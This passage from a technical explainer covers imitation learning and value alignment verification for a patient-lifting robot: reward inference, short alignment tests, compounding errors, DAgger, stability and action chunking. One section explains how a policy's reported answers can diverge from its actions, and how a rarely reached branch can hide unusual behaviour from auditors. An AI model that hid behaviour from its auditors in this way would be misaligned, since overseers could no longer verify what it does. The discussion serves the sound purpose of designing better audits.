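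Normalising the loss doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the robot can perform only the fast lift, and a random policy would choose equally among the slow, fast and very slow lifts. The normalised loss is 0.86 under the true reward but about 0.03 under the inferred reward, so the robot concludes that it has enough demonstrations, even with a strict threshold of 0.1.

Caution can even lead to a worse outcome when the candidate rewards leave out a relevant feature. If the paved path in the meal example crosses an ambulance bay and no candidate reward includes a term for ambulances, the cautious robot takes the path, while the less cautious one avoids the bay by crossing the lawn.

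Trinh and colleagues tested how noisy demonstrations affect their loss rule. The rate of false declarations stayed below 5% until around 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and overall accuracy stayed above 95% until around 30% were. They suggest a calibration stage before teaching begins, in which the robot estimates how reliable the person is and sets $\beta$ accordingly. That would help with the hurried nurse if she were equally hurried during calibration.

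If several human models are plausible, BROIL can maximise its lowest objective across them. This remains a linear program, with a separate $\sigma$ and set of $z_i$ for each model. The robot could also hold back some demonstrations and stop asking for more only if the loss bound is low enough and the model predicts choice frequencies that roughly match those in the held-back demonstrations. This needs more demonstrations, and it can't detect a missing feature that never affected a choice.

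Some departures from the standard model are regular enough to learn. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) model a person who acts as if bad outcomes were more or less likely than they are. Their robot chooses situations for new demonstrations that are likely to reveal attitudes to risk the earlier ones did not show. In their experiments, this made learning faster and less variable.

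## Testing alignment with a small set of questions

A hospital that buys a finished robot may have neither the demonstrations nor the learned reward, but it can still question the robot. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) studied how a person can check a trained agent with as few questions as possible. They compare the check to a driving test. Such a check needs less information than learning a reward, because the answers only have to separate the robots that pass from those that fail.

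### Exact and approximate alignment

A policy $\pi$ is *approximately aligned* with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if its loss is at most $\varepsilon$ from every state:

$$V^*_{R^*}(s) - V^{\pi}_{R^*}(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } s.$$

It is *exactly aligned* if this holds with $\varepsilon = 0$. The condition is stricter than a bound on average policy loss, because a robot that mishandles one rare kind of patient can have a tiny average loss and still fail it.

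If the human knows her reward and can compute the best actions, she can check exact alignment by asking what the robot would do in every state. That takes 81 questions on a 9 by 9 grid and is impractical when states are camera images. A shorter test requires inferring what the robot would do in states the human didn't ask about. Exact short tests therefore assume that the robot uses the same features as the human and is *rational*, meaning that it acts optimally under some reward of its own, $w'^{\top}\phi(s)$.

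### How preferences cut the space of rewards

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the feature counts from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the human's optimal policy afterwards. Suppose that she has a single best action $a^*$ in each state. A rational robot with weights $w'$ is then exactly aligned if and only if

$$w'^{\top}\left(\mu(s,a^*) - \mu(s,b)\right) > 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every other action } b.$$

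These inequalities mean that no single departure from the human's policy increases the expected return under the robot's reward function. A basic result of dynamic programming then implies that no combination of departures does either. The inequalities must be strict, because if the robot's reward weights are all zero, every policy has the same return and the robot might follow any of them.

Each inequality divides the space of weights in half along a flat boundary through the origin. The aligned rewards are those that satisfy every inequality, and together they form a cone. A grid with 81 cells and four actions gives 243 inequalities, but many are redundant because the others imply them. A linear program can check each inequality by minimizing its left-hand side while the others hold and the weights stay between −1 and 1. If the minimum is not negative, the inequality is redundant and can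 be removed.

### A two-question test for the lifting robot

Suppose a nurse gives strain and time a weight of 0.5 each, and the robot has to choose a lift in each of three situations. The robot's weights, $a'$ on strain and $b'$ on time, could be any numbers, even negative ones. Each pair in the table gives units of strain, then units of time.

| Situation | Nurse's choice | Alternative | The robot agrees if |
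|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lift | slow (1, 4) | fast (5, 2) | $b' < 2a'$ |
| Ordinary lift | slow (1, 4) | very slow (1, 9) | $b' > 0$ |
| Heavy patient | hoist (2, 7) | by hand (8, 3) | $b' < 1.5a'$ |
| Patient already sitting up | quick (3, 1) | careful (2, 3) | $b' > 0.5a'$ |

The last two conditions imply the first two, since

$$2a' - b' = 1.5\,(1.5a' - b') + 0.5\,(b' - 0.5a'),$$

$$b' = 0.5\,(1.5a' - b') + 1.5\,(b' - 0.5a').$$

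If both brackets are positive, so are both left-hand sides. The hospital therefore needs to ask only about the heavy patient and the one who is sitting up. A single either-or question would not be enough, because it leaves half of the plane and the aligned weights fill only a narrow wedge. Two questions are always enough with two features, however many situations there are, but with three or more features the cone can have any number of faces, and each face needs its own question.

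The next table compares this test with two others on robots whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The values of $a'$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 73% of the robots are misaligned.

| Test | Misaligned robots that pass | Largest loss among robots that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy patient and patient sitting up | 0% | 0 |
| Ordinary lift and heavy patient | 45% | 0.5 |
| Ordinary lift only | 55% | 1 |

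The second test is good enough for a hospital that tolerates a loss of 0.5. Choosing the careful lift for the patient who is sitting up results in exactly that loss, so the question about this patient is unnecessary. The previously redundant comparison between slow and very slow is now needed to rule out robots whose rewards favor delay. With more features or longer tasks, the rewards within the tolerance may not form a single cone, and approximate alignment becomes harder to verify.

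A pass also applies only to the situations the hospital used to build the test. A robot with weights of 0.45 on strain and 0.55 on time passes the first test, but on another ward, where the choice is between lifts of (2, 12) and (13, 2), the robot prefers the second lift while the nurse prefers the first.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose that the robot reports its weights $w'$ and that every feature lies between 0 and 1. Because the robot's policy is optimal under $w'$, splitting the human's weights $w$ into $w'$ and $w - w'$ gives

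$$V^*_{R^*}(s) - V^{\pi}_{R^*}(s) \le \frac{\|w - w'\|_1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the physics, so one report covers every ward in which the robot uses these features and plans optimally. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if the weights differ by 0.01 in total, the loss is at most 0.1.

### What the human and the robot can report

The guarantee depends on what each side can put into words. If the human can write down her reward, the cases are as follows.

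| What a rational robot provides | Questions needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 | Exact |
| Its reward for chosen states | At most one per feature | Exact |
| Preferences between outcomes | One per non-redundant cut | Exact |
| Its action in every state | One per state | Exact, even if the robot is not rational |
| Its action in selected states | Chosen by the tester | Usually heuristic |

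In the second row, the rewards of enough different states give linear equations that can be solved for the weights. In the third row, if the physics is random, the robot has to compare average outcomes instead of single recordings.

Actions are harder to interpret because they don't reveal what the robot plans to do next. A nurse may reach for a sling to start a slow lift, while a robot may reach for it to start a fast one. So a correct first action doesn't establish that the robot's weights are on the correct side of a cut, because $\mu(s,a)$ assumes that the human's policy chooses every later action.

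One heuristic is to test the robot only in *critical states*, where the best action beats the average action by a wide margin. In the lifting example, the margin is 1.17 for an ordinary lift, 0.5 for the heavy patient and 0.25 for the patient who is sitting up. A two-question test therefore uses the ordinary lift and the heavy patient. 45% of the misaligned robots pass this test, but their largest loss is only 0.5. Another heuristic is to query the robot's actions in the states that produced the non-redundant cuts.

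Brown, Schneider and colleagues tried heuristic and approximate tests on a wide range of grid worlds and in a driving simulator with continuous states. Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rebuilt the method from scratch over about two months and confirmed that short tests were highly accurate, with few false passes or false failures. The experiments in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* also included rewards that depend non-linearly on the features, and robots with more available actions. These experiments used grids, so they are weak evidence about robot arms.

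If the human can't write down her reward, the test has to be built from her answers to comparisons, and it may miss disagreements that only a comparison she never made would reveal. Asking random questions gives a weaker guarantee. If a robot matches a nurse's answers on 59 independently drawn comparisons, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the robot disagrees with her on at most 5% of such comparisons. But if the nurse answers one comparison in 20 incorrectly, even a perfectly aligned robot will match all 59 of her answers only about 5% of the time.

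The shortest test is especially sensitive to such slips because the surviving cuts lie closest to the nurse's own weights, so they tend to come from choices where her preference is weakest. In the lifting example, the options in the two surviving questions differ in reward by only 0.5 and 1, while the slow lift beats the very slow one by 2.5. If she follows the Boltzmann model, she gets both surviving questions right only 46% of the time with $\beta = 1$, but 99% of the time with $\beta = 10$. A tester who doubts her consistency should repeat these questions or accept some disagreement.

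### Features that the questions never vary

Suppose the lifting robot also gets a reward for staying near its charging station. In every test situation, both lifts happen in the same place, so this reward cancels out of the comparison and the robot passes whatever weight it gives the reward. The two cuts limit the weights on strain and time but not the weight on staying near the station.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give a driving example in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*. In the recordings, a driver always stops for people crossing the road with dogs, and no dog ever crosses alone. A car may learn a reward that makes it stop for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. All three rewards explain the recordings, so comparisons between the recordings can't distinguish them.

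In REVEALE, a method from Mahmud and colleagues, the robot explains its reward by giving the reward of a state and how much each feature contributed to it. Their paper *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* describes a car that attributes 0.5 to a person and dogs together, 0.25 to the person, 0.15 to the dogs and 0.1 to other objects. From the low figure for dogs, the tester can see that the car may not stop for a stray. If the tester rejects the explanation, REVEALE draws another reward from a Bayesian REX posterior, and the tester chooses the better of the two explanations. REVEALE then updates the posterior and repeats these steps until the most probable reward passes every test.

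Mahmud and colleagues criticize value alignment verification for detecting a misaligned reward without repairing it, and for being unable to verify performance in situations that never came up in training. The second criticism is fair when the tester has only comparisons from familiar situations, but it is too strong when the robot truthfully reports linear weights on shared features, because the bound on the weights covers new situations too.

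For a linear reward, the gradient that REVEALE uses as an explanation is the list of weights. One exact correction from the tester is therefore enough to determine the reward, just as one report of the weights is enough to decide the test. If the tester can only rank randomly generated pairs of explanations, each ranking halves the ambiguity on average, as a random comparison of recordings would. A saliency map is less informative because it shows the size of each gradient without its sign, so it can't distinguish a robot that avoids strain from one that seeks it.

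In five small test domains, REVEALE predicted rewards in unfamiliar states better than Bayesian REX and T-REX did, and usually led to safer routes. But the linear version gives zero probability to any reward that contradicts the tester's feedback, so a single mistaken approval can permanently eliminate the true reward. Mahmud and colleagues leave formal guarantees for imperfect testers to future work.

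### Continuous choices

Exact alignment can be impossible to verify with a finite number of comparisons when the robot can vary its actions smoothly. Suppose a lift at speed $x$ causes $x$ units of strain and takes $1/x$ units of time. The robot minimises $a'x + b'/x$, where $a'$ and $b'$ are its weights on strain and time, so its best speed is $\sqrt{b'/a'}$. A nurse with equal weights wants a speed of exactly 1. Any robot with unequal weights chooses a different speed, so the wedge of aligned weights shrinks to the line $a' = b'$.

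Tolerating a small loss solves the problem. If the hospital accepts a loss of 0.05, the ratio $b'/a'$ can lie anywhere between about 0.53 and 1.88. Two questions are then enough. The hospital asks whether the robot prefers a speed of 1 over 1.87, and whether it prefers a speed of 1 over 0.54. The robot answers yes to both only if the ratio lies between 0.54 and 1.87, which is just inside the allowed range.

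This works because a single number describes each robot in the example. In a task with continuous states and many features, the tester can generate only a sample of the cuts, so a robot that satisfies every cut in the sample may still violate others.

### When the answers don't match the policy

A robot can report perfect reward weights and still act badly because its planner is poor. A cloned policy has no reward function to report, and if a separate language model answers the questions, its answers need not match the commands sent to the motors. Both cases violate the rationality assumption, so the short test loses its guarantee.

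Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, show how much then depends on that assumption. Their example has $M$ branches, and chance decides which one the robot enters. There are $M$ possible policies, each of which takes an unusual action on its own branch and behaves normally on all the others. An auditor may pick any state and see the policy's exact action probabilities there. A question about one branch rules out only one candidate, so after $n$ questions the auditor identifies the policy with probability at most

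$$\frac{n+1}{M}.$$

With 1,000 branches, an auditor needs at least 949 questions for a 95% chance of success. If the auditor sees only sampled actions, and the unusual behaviour differs from normal behaviour by a KL divergence of $\beta$, detecting whether any of the $M$ branches hides it takes at least on the order of $M/\beta$ samples.

All the policies in this example are optimal under the stated reward, so a value alignment test should pass them all. But the number of questions needed doesn't depend on the reward. If the unusual action meant dropping the patient, the branch would be just as hard to find. A rational robot with a few reward weights doesn't pose this problem, because the same weights determine what it does on every branch. Shihab and colleagues also stress that a large number of near-optimal policies doesn't by itself make auditing hard. A few questions can be enough if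 each answer reveals a lot about the policy.

Auditors can examine the robot's behaviour instead of relying on its answers. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) does this for language models by inferring a distribution over the rewards a model may be optimising, then checking whether those rewards are useful for further training. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) proposes that several people watch a robot's recordings and mark each stretch as acceptable or not. The robot would then come with a sheet giving the share of acceptable stretches for each task. This requires neither rationality nor shared features, but the share describes only the runs that people watched, and the paper outlines the method without a guarantee.

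Watching takes time, so the auditors' choice of situations matters. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) directs a limited number of tests to states that the agent will visit often but existing logs barely cover. For the lifting robot, these might be lifts with a new kind of bed that does not appear in the logs.

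## How small imitation errors grow in continuous control

Behaviour cloning never estimates what the demonstrator wants, but it could still produce an aligned robot. If the probability distribution over complete runs, from the first state and action to the last, is the same whether the nurse or the robot is in control, both get the same expected return under every reward function. This result doesn't require a list of features or a reward that is linear in them. The reward can even depend on the order of events, such as checking the straps before lifting.

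The match doesn't have to be perfect. For any reward whose return lies between 0 and $B$,

$$\left|V_R^{\mathrm{demo}} - V_R^{\pi}\right| \le B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P_{\mathrm{demo}}, P_{\pi}).$$

The *total variation distance* TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If TV is 0.02, the robot's expected return differs from the nurse's by at most 2% of the range of possible returns, whatever she values. As with feature matching, the bound is relative to the nurse and does not include her own shortfall.

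Supervised training doesn't ensure such a match, because it only reduces the robot's mistakes in states that the nurse visited. Once the robot is working, its own actions determine which states it reaches. If it lets the sling sag a little further than any nurse did, the camera shows a scene that is missing from the data. The network's next command is then unreliable and may make the sag worse. This mismatch between the distributions of the training data and the situations in use is called *distribution shift*. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that it leads to compounding errors and a bound on the shortfall that grows with the square of the task's length.

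### Why the loss can grow with the square of the task length

Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. As long as the robot has made no mistake, it picks a different action from the nurse's with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. In the worst case, one mistake leaves it lost for good, with no reward from then on. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. The first mistake happens at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs at most the $H-t+1$ rewards that remain, so

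$$V^{\mathrm{demo}} - V^{\pi} \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \le \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With one mistake per 1,000 steps, the sum is 4.9 for a 100-step task and 368 for a 1,000-step task. If each mistake removed only one step's reward, the losses would be 0.1 and 1.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces DAgger, an algorithm that addresses the cause of error growth by collecting data in the states the robot itself visits.

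1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run a mixture of the robot's policy and the expert's.
3. Ask the expert which action she would have taken in each state along the way.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, retrain and return to step 2.

In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the mixture in round $t$ is $\beta_t\pi^* + (1-\beta_t)\hat\pi_t$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $\hat\pi_t$ is the robot's.

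Now $\varepsilon$ can measure how often the robot errs in the states it reaches itself. Suppose that a wrong action adds at most $\mu$ to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. We can get from a run by the expert to a run by the robot through a series of runs in which the robot hands control to the expert one step later each time. Each change adds at most $\varepsilon\mu$ on average, and there are $H$ changes, so together they add at most $\varepsilon\mu H$. For 1,000 steps, one mistake per 1,000 steps and $\mu = 5$, this is 5 instead of 368. But if a single mistake can make the robot drop the patient, $\mu$ may be as large as $H$, and the bound again grows quadratically with $H$.

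Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner. In a hospital the method is harder to use, because the robot has to get into trouble before the nurse can say how to get out of it. (A robot can also request help only when it is unsure, which needs a calibrated measure of its uncertainty.)

### How many demonstrations this takes

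Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid the quadratic growth altogether. For a task with $S$ states and a deterministic demonstrator, they proved that cloning from $N$ demonstrations has an expected shortfall of at most about

$$\frac{S H^2}{N}.$$

In the worst case no algorithm does better, even one that queries the demonstrator during $N$ runs of its own, as DAgger does. Some states never appear in those $N$ runs, so the learner has no data on what the demonstrator would do there or where other actions would lead. In a worst-case task, a wrong guess in such a state can be penalized for the rest of the run. This is consistent with DAgger's bound, because $\mu$ is close to $H$ in such a task.

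Knowing the physics reduces the number of demonstrations needed. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, and ignoring constants, bringing the shortfall below 10 takes a million demonstrations according to the formula. An algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues that is given the transition probabilities needs about 100,000. It copies the demonstrator in recorded states and chooses its actions elsewhere so that the overall distribution of states resembles the demonstrator's.

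These results allow a completely separate policy for every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the dependence on length can disappear when one set of parameters governs the whole run. For a deterministic demonstrator the reason is short. Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate policy would disagree with the nurse at least once during one of her runs. It reproduces $n$ independent demonstrations exactly with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Applying the union bound to a finite set $\Pi$ of candidates, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate that fits all the demonstrations has

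$$p \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Given the same starting state and the same chance events, the robot's run is identical to the nurse's unless they choose different actions at some step. Its shortfall is therefore at most $B\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $B$ is the range of returns. With a million candidates, 500 demonstrations and 95% confidence, this is 3.4% of the range, however long the task lasts. If every step earns a reward, then $B = H$ and the bound in points grows linearly with $H$ instead of quadratically.

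Foster and colleagues obtain this rate with the logarithmic loss, the usual objective for cloning a policy that outputs probabilities. Summing the logarithms over a run gives the log-probability of the whole run, so the loss measures how likely a policy is to produce entire demonstrations, not just isolated steps. The loss also works for demonstrators who choose actions at random, but then the error can again grow quadratically when every step earns a reward, unless mistakes are recoverable in a sense similar to DAgger's.

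The set of candidate policies must also contain the demonstrator's own policy, and some measure of the set's size must be limited, which is hard to verify for a large neural network. If each step has its own policy, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$, which restores the quadratic rate that Rajaraman and colleagues found. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the expert can't improve on logarithmic-loss cloning in general.

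### Why continuous actions are different

The argument above treats any disagreement as a total failure. This is reasonable for a joystick with a few positions, but a lifting speed can take any value. If the nurse lifts at 100 mm per second and the robot at 100.1, their commands never match, and the total variation distance between the two deterministic policies is 1, the same as between a gentle lift and a drop. The Hellinger distance, which Foster and colleagues use in their analysis, is also at its maximum. The bound then gives a shortfall of at most $B$, which was already known.

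More demonstrations don't solve this. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) considered a learner that estimates a curve no steeper than 45 degrees from $n$ exact samples. The typical error can shrink as $1/n$, yet in the worst case the estimate at a new point still differs from the true value with probability 1. Rounding all commands to a grid would make exact matches possible but would introduce its own errors.

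So the size of an error matters, as does what happens to it later. Suppose the robot is 1 mm off course and the deviation grows by 10% at every step. After 100 steps it is

$$1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}781 \text{ mm},$$

which is more than 13 m. (A real arm would reach the end of its range, or hit something, long before that.) If the deviation shrinks by 10% at every step instead, it is below a ten-thousandth of a millimetre after 100 steps. Even if the robot makes a new 1 mm error at every step, the total never exceeds $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ mm. Better training can't easily make up for growth. Halving the initial error delays any given deviation by only about seven steps.

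Control theorists call a system *stable* when deviations die out. Let $x_t$ be the state, $u_t$ the command and $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ the physics. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability, in which any two runs satisfy

$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{t-k}\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

for some $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The influence of every past difference thus fades exponentially. The physics is *open-loop* stable if this holds for commands fixed in advance, as with a damped arm that settles wherever someone tells it to go. A broom balanced on a palm is not open-loop stable, but it can be *closed-loop* stable, meaning that deviations die out when somebody watches the broom and reacts.

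If the robot's own policy makes the system closed-loop stable, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C(2+L)}{1-\rho}$$

times the sum of its average action errors in the demonstrated states, where $L$ limits how sharply the policy's output can change with the state. With $C = 1$, $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$ the factor is 30, regardless of how long the task is.

The total variation bound covered every bounded reward, but this one covers only rewards that change gradually with the state and action. A nurse who cares whether a hook has caught the sling may value two positions 1 mm apart very differently, so staying close to her path doesn't guarantee the robot a similar return by her standards.

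### A stable task that simple copying makes unstable

Simchowitz and colleagues show that copying a demonstrator can be unsafe even when the physics is open-loop stable and remains stable under the demonstrator's control, because the physics combined with the robot's policy forms a different system that may be unstable.

The construction uses two tasks that look the same in the demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and commands are added to the state. For one choice of constants, the tasks evolve as follows without commands.

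| | Next $x$ | Next $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | $1.4x + 0.6y$ | $-0.6x + 0.2y$ |
| Task B | $-0.9x + 0.6y$ | $0.2y$ |

Both tasks are open-loop stable. In task A, a positive $x$ makes $y$ negative, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back. The demonstrator always starts with $x = 0$ and adds $-0.6y$ to the first coordinate, which cancels the term in $y$. So $x$ stays at zero, $y$ shrinks, and the recordings from the two tasks are identical.

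A robot that copies this also cancels the term in $y$, which removes the pull that kept $x$ from growing. It has never seen a nonzero $x$ but must still choose a response to one. If its policy is smooth, the response to a small deviation is roughly $ax$ for some number $a$. At each step $x$ is then multiplied by $1.4 + a$ in task A and by $a - 0.9$ in task B. These factors differ by 2.3, so for any $a$, at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more, and a small deviation grows by at least 15% per step in that task. The demonstrator knows which task she faces and would use $a = -1.4$ in task A or $a = 0.9$ in task B, which returns $x$ to zero in one step.

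The full construction adds a region where the demonstrator's action follows an unknown curve. The robot can only estimate the curve, with an error $\varepsilon_n$ that shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows, and this error pushes $x$ away from zero. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some task in the family the expected error in use is at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

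where $M$ limits the policy's curvature. Yet a smooth policy can reach an error of order $\varepsilon_n$ on the demonstrated states. If $\varepsilon_n$ falls as $1/n$, every additional 100 steps require about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep the first term the same.

This result applies to any learner that has only recordings and returns a smooth policy that depends only on the current state, provided any randomness in the policy is the same in every state. This includes behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment, and offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the reward. The result does not apply to learners that know the physics, because they can restrict themselves to policies that keep the system stable. The planner-based methods in earlier sections assume that the learner knows the physics.

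If the physics is not open-loop stable and the state has enough dimensions, the error can double at every step for every learner and every kind of policy, including those with memory. Changing the training algorithm does not help in that case, and only different data can.

When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on their open-loop stable construction, the policies' error when run rose during training, while their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random commands performed better than every learned policy. A hospital that monitored only the held-out error would have kept training its robot while the robot's performance got worse.

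In many tasks, errors grow less than in these worst cases. Foster and colleagues used behavior cloning to train a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions, and found that its shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, didn't grow with the length of the walk.

### Executing several actions before looking again

*Action chunking* means predicting a sequence of actions from one observation and executing all or part of it before taking another. If the physical system is open-loop stable, deviations have time to die out while the chunk runs, whereas a badly trained policy may amplify them each time it reacts to a new observation. This is an exception to control engineers' usual advice against acting for long without feedback.

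A simplified calculation shows how long a chunk has to be. Suppose that the physics shrinks a deviation by a factor $\rho$ per step, and that each new prediction can enlarge it by a factor $K$. A chunk of $\ell$ steps multiplies the deviation by $K\rho^{\ell}$, which is below 1 when

$$\ell > \frac{\ln K}{\ln(1/\rho)}.$$

With $K = 5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, chunks of 16 steps are enough. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove a rigorous version in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They cap the squared distance between the robot's run and the demonstrator's at 1 per step and sum it over the run. For long enough chunks, this sum is at most a constant times the squared prediction error on the demonstrations, and the constant doesn't depend on the task's length.

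The theorem requires open-loop stable physics. It also requires each chunk to contain the actions some policy would take in a simulation that the policy keeps stable, though the simulation may differ from the real physics. Chunking doesn't contradict the lower bound for stable physics, because that bound doesn't cover robots that act on an old state, as they do partway through a chunk.

In a simulated precision-insertion task, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 runs by an expert policy. The success rate rose greatly when the policies executed slightly longer chunks of actions before observing again. The number of actions predicted at a time mattered much less, so the benefit came mainly from acting without new observations. Chunking severely hurt performance in a simulated running robot whose physics is not open-loop stable.

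Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly all leading robot policies use chunks. Their experiments suggest that stability is only part of the reason chunking improves performance. They trained policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from the camera image ten steps earlier, probably because people react with a delay. A *delayed policy*, which chooses one action at a time from an old observation, succeeded at least as often as chunking on these tasks.

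A delayed policy can't react to its latest mistakes either, so reduced compounding could still explain this result. In other settings, delay alone didn't account for the whole benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to averaging, since a policy that predicts 20 steps ahead has learned 20 different relations between observations and actions. By choosing the delay at random, they matched chunking in all their tests, including those on real robots. Chunking's success in practice is therefore weak evidence that deviations shrink in the way Zhang and colleagues assume.

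Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the assumption more directly in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. From each state he ran the same sequence of actions with and without a small error in the first action, then fitted an exponential to the distance between the two runs over 24 steps. He counted a state as stable if the fitted distance at least halved and as unstable if it at least doubled, and required either result to be statistically clear.

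| Fitted over | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 0–5.5% of states | 3–31% of states |
| 8 steps | 0–6.8% of states | 40–85% of states |

The ranges are across tasks and sources of states. Deviations typically grew quickly during the first few steps and then levelled off, which is why many more states look unstable over the shorter window. Over 24 steps, the median growth was between about 15% and 90%, far below the nearly tenfold increase that 10% growth per step would produce. But on the eight tasks from two of the three benchmarks, at least one state in twenty had a fitted growth rate above 10% per step.

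Replanning from a new observation at every step often stopped the deviation from clearly growing, but rarely made it shrink. Only 3 to 88 of the tested states per task were clearly stable under replanning, and these included almost none of the states where a deviation had grown during a chunk. This single-author preprint measures how single errors spread, but doesn't test which chunk length completes more tasks. Still, the steady shrinking that the chunking theorem requires seems rare in these simulations.

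### Showing the robot how to recover

The two tasks in the construction look alike because the demonstrator never leaves $x = 0$. A small random push would reveal which task she is performing, since she would respond with $-1.4x$ in one and $0.9x$ in the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose adding noise during the demonstrations.

1. Record some runs normally.
2. In the remaining runs, let the computer add a random amount to each of the expert's commands before the motors receive it.
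3. Store the command that the expert intended, without the noise.
4. Train on all the runs together with ordinary behaviour cloning.

If half of the runs are noisy, the squared deviation over $T$ steps is at most about

$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2}$$

times the squared prediction error on the combined data, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The bound grows only linearly with the length of the task, and the physics doesn't have to be open-loop stable. What it requires is that the demonstrator keeps the system stable, that the physics and both policies are smooth, and that $\sigma$ stays below a limit set by this smoothness.

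The noise can be the same in every direction, because it spreads furthest in the directions where errors grow quickly. The data therefore contain the most examples of recovery in the directions where recovery is most important. There are few examples for directions in which errors die out, but errors there have little effect.

Storing the intended command is essential. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the noisy commands instead, performance in the simulated running task collapsed at high noise levels, but it improved when they trained on the intended commands. Training only on noisy runs also leaves an error that more data can't remove, because the noise shifts the runs away from normal operation. In simulated running and humanoid tasks, their method performed about as well as DAgger without asking the expert about the robot's mistakes.

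For the hospital robot, adding noise means deliberately shaking the arm while a nurse lifts a patient by remote control. She could use a dummy instead, but it wouldn't tense up or grab the rail as a patient might. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. The theorem also assumes that the expert's intended command depends only on the current state, but a person with a reaction delay is still responding to the state before the noise moved the arm.

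Random pushes are unnecessary if the demonstrations vary enough on their own. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential error growth when the demonstrator keeps the system stable and the states she visits are spread smoothly in all directions. A dozen careful lifts by one nurse probably don't meet this condition.

### Low-level controllers and diffusion policies

Another option is to stabilize the robot before learning starts. Many robot policies output a target position for the hand, and a fast conventional controller moves the joints towards it. The arm and controller together then behave like the damped arm described earlier, because a small error in one target fades as the controller follows the next. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why chunking works in manipulation but fails when the policy controls the joints directly.

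Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, turn the idea into a theorem. Their policy predicts sequences of actions together with low-level controllers that pull the robot back towards the planned path, and they add noise to the training data. They measure the difference between the robot's and the expert's actions by the *1-Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Lifting speeds of 100 and 100.1 mm per second are 0.1 apart on this measure but maximally far apart in total variation. The constants in the theorem's bound grow polynomially with the controllers' stability parameters.

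This approach covers demonstrators who remember what they did earlier, and those who sometimes go left around an obstacle and sometimes right. It needs no interaction with the expert during training, but it assumes a procedure that produces stabilising controllers along every demonstration. Engineers can supply such a procedure more easily for an arm that moves freely than for one holding a person.

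The predictions can come from a *diffusion policy*, a neural network that starts from random numbers and gradually removes noise until an action sequence remains. Researchers usually choose such models because demonstrators do the same task in different ways. Simchowitz and colleagues found that the models also help on their construction, where each state has only one right action. Diffusion policies had smaller errors in use than ordinary cloning, as did the noise method of Block and colleagues, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the errors further. Randomness that varies with the state can sometimes cancel a deviation that any smooth deterministic response would enlarge. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a general class of such random policies, the error in use still shrinks more slowly with additional data than the error on the demonstrations.

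### What remains unchecked on real robots

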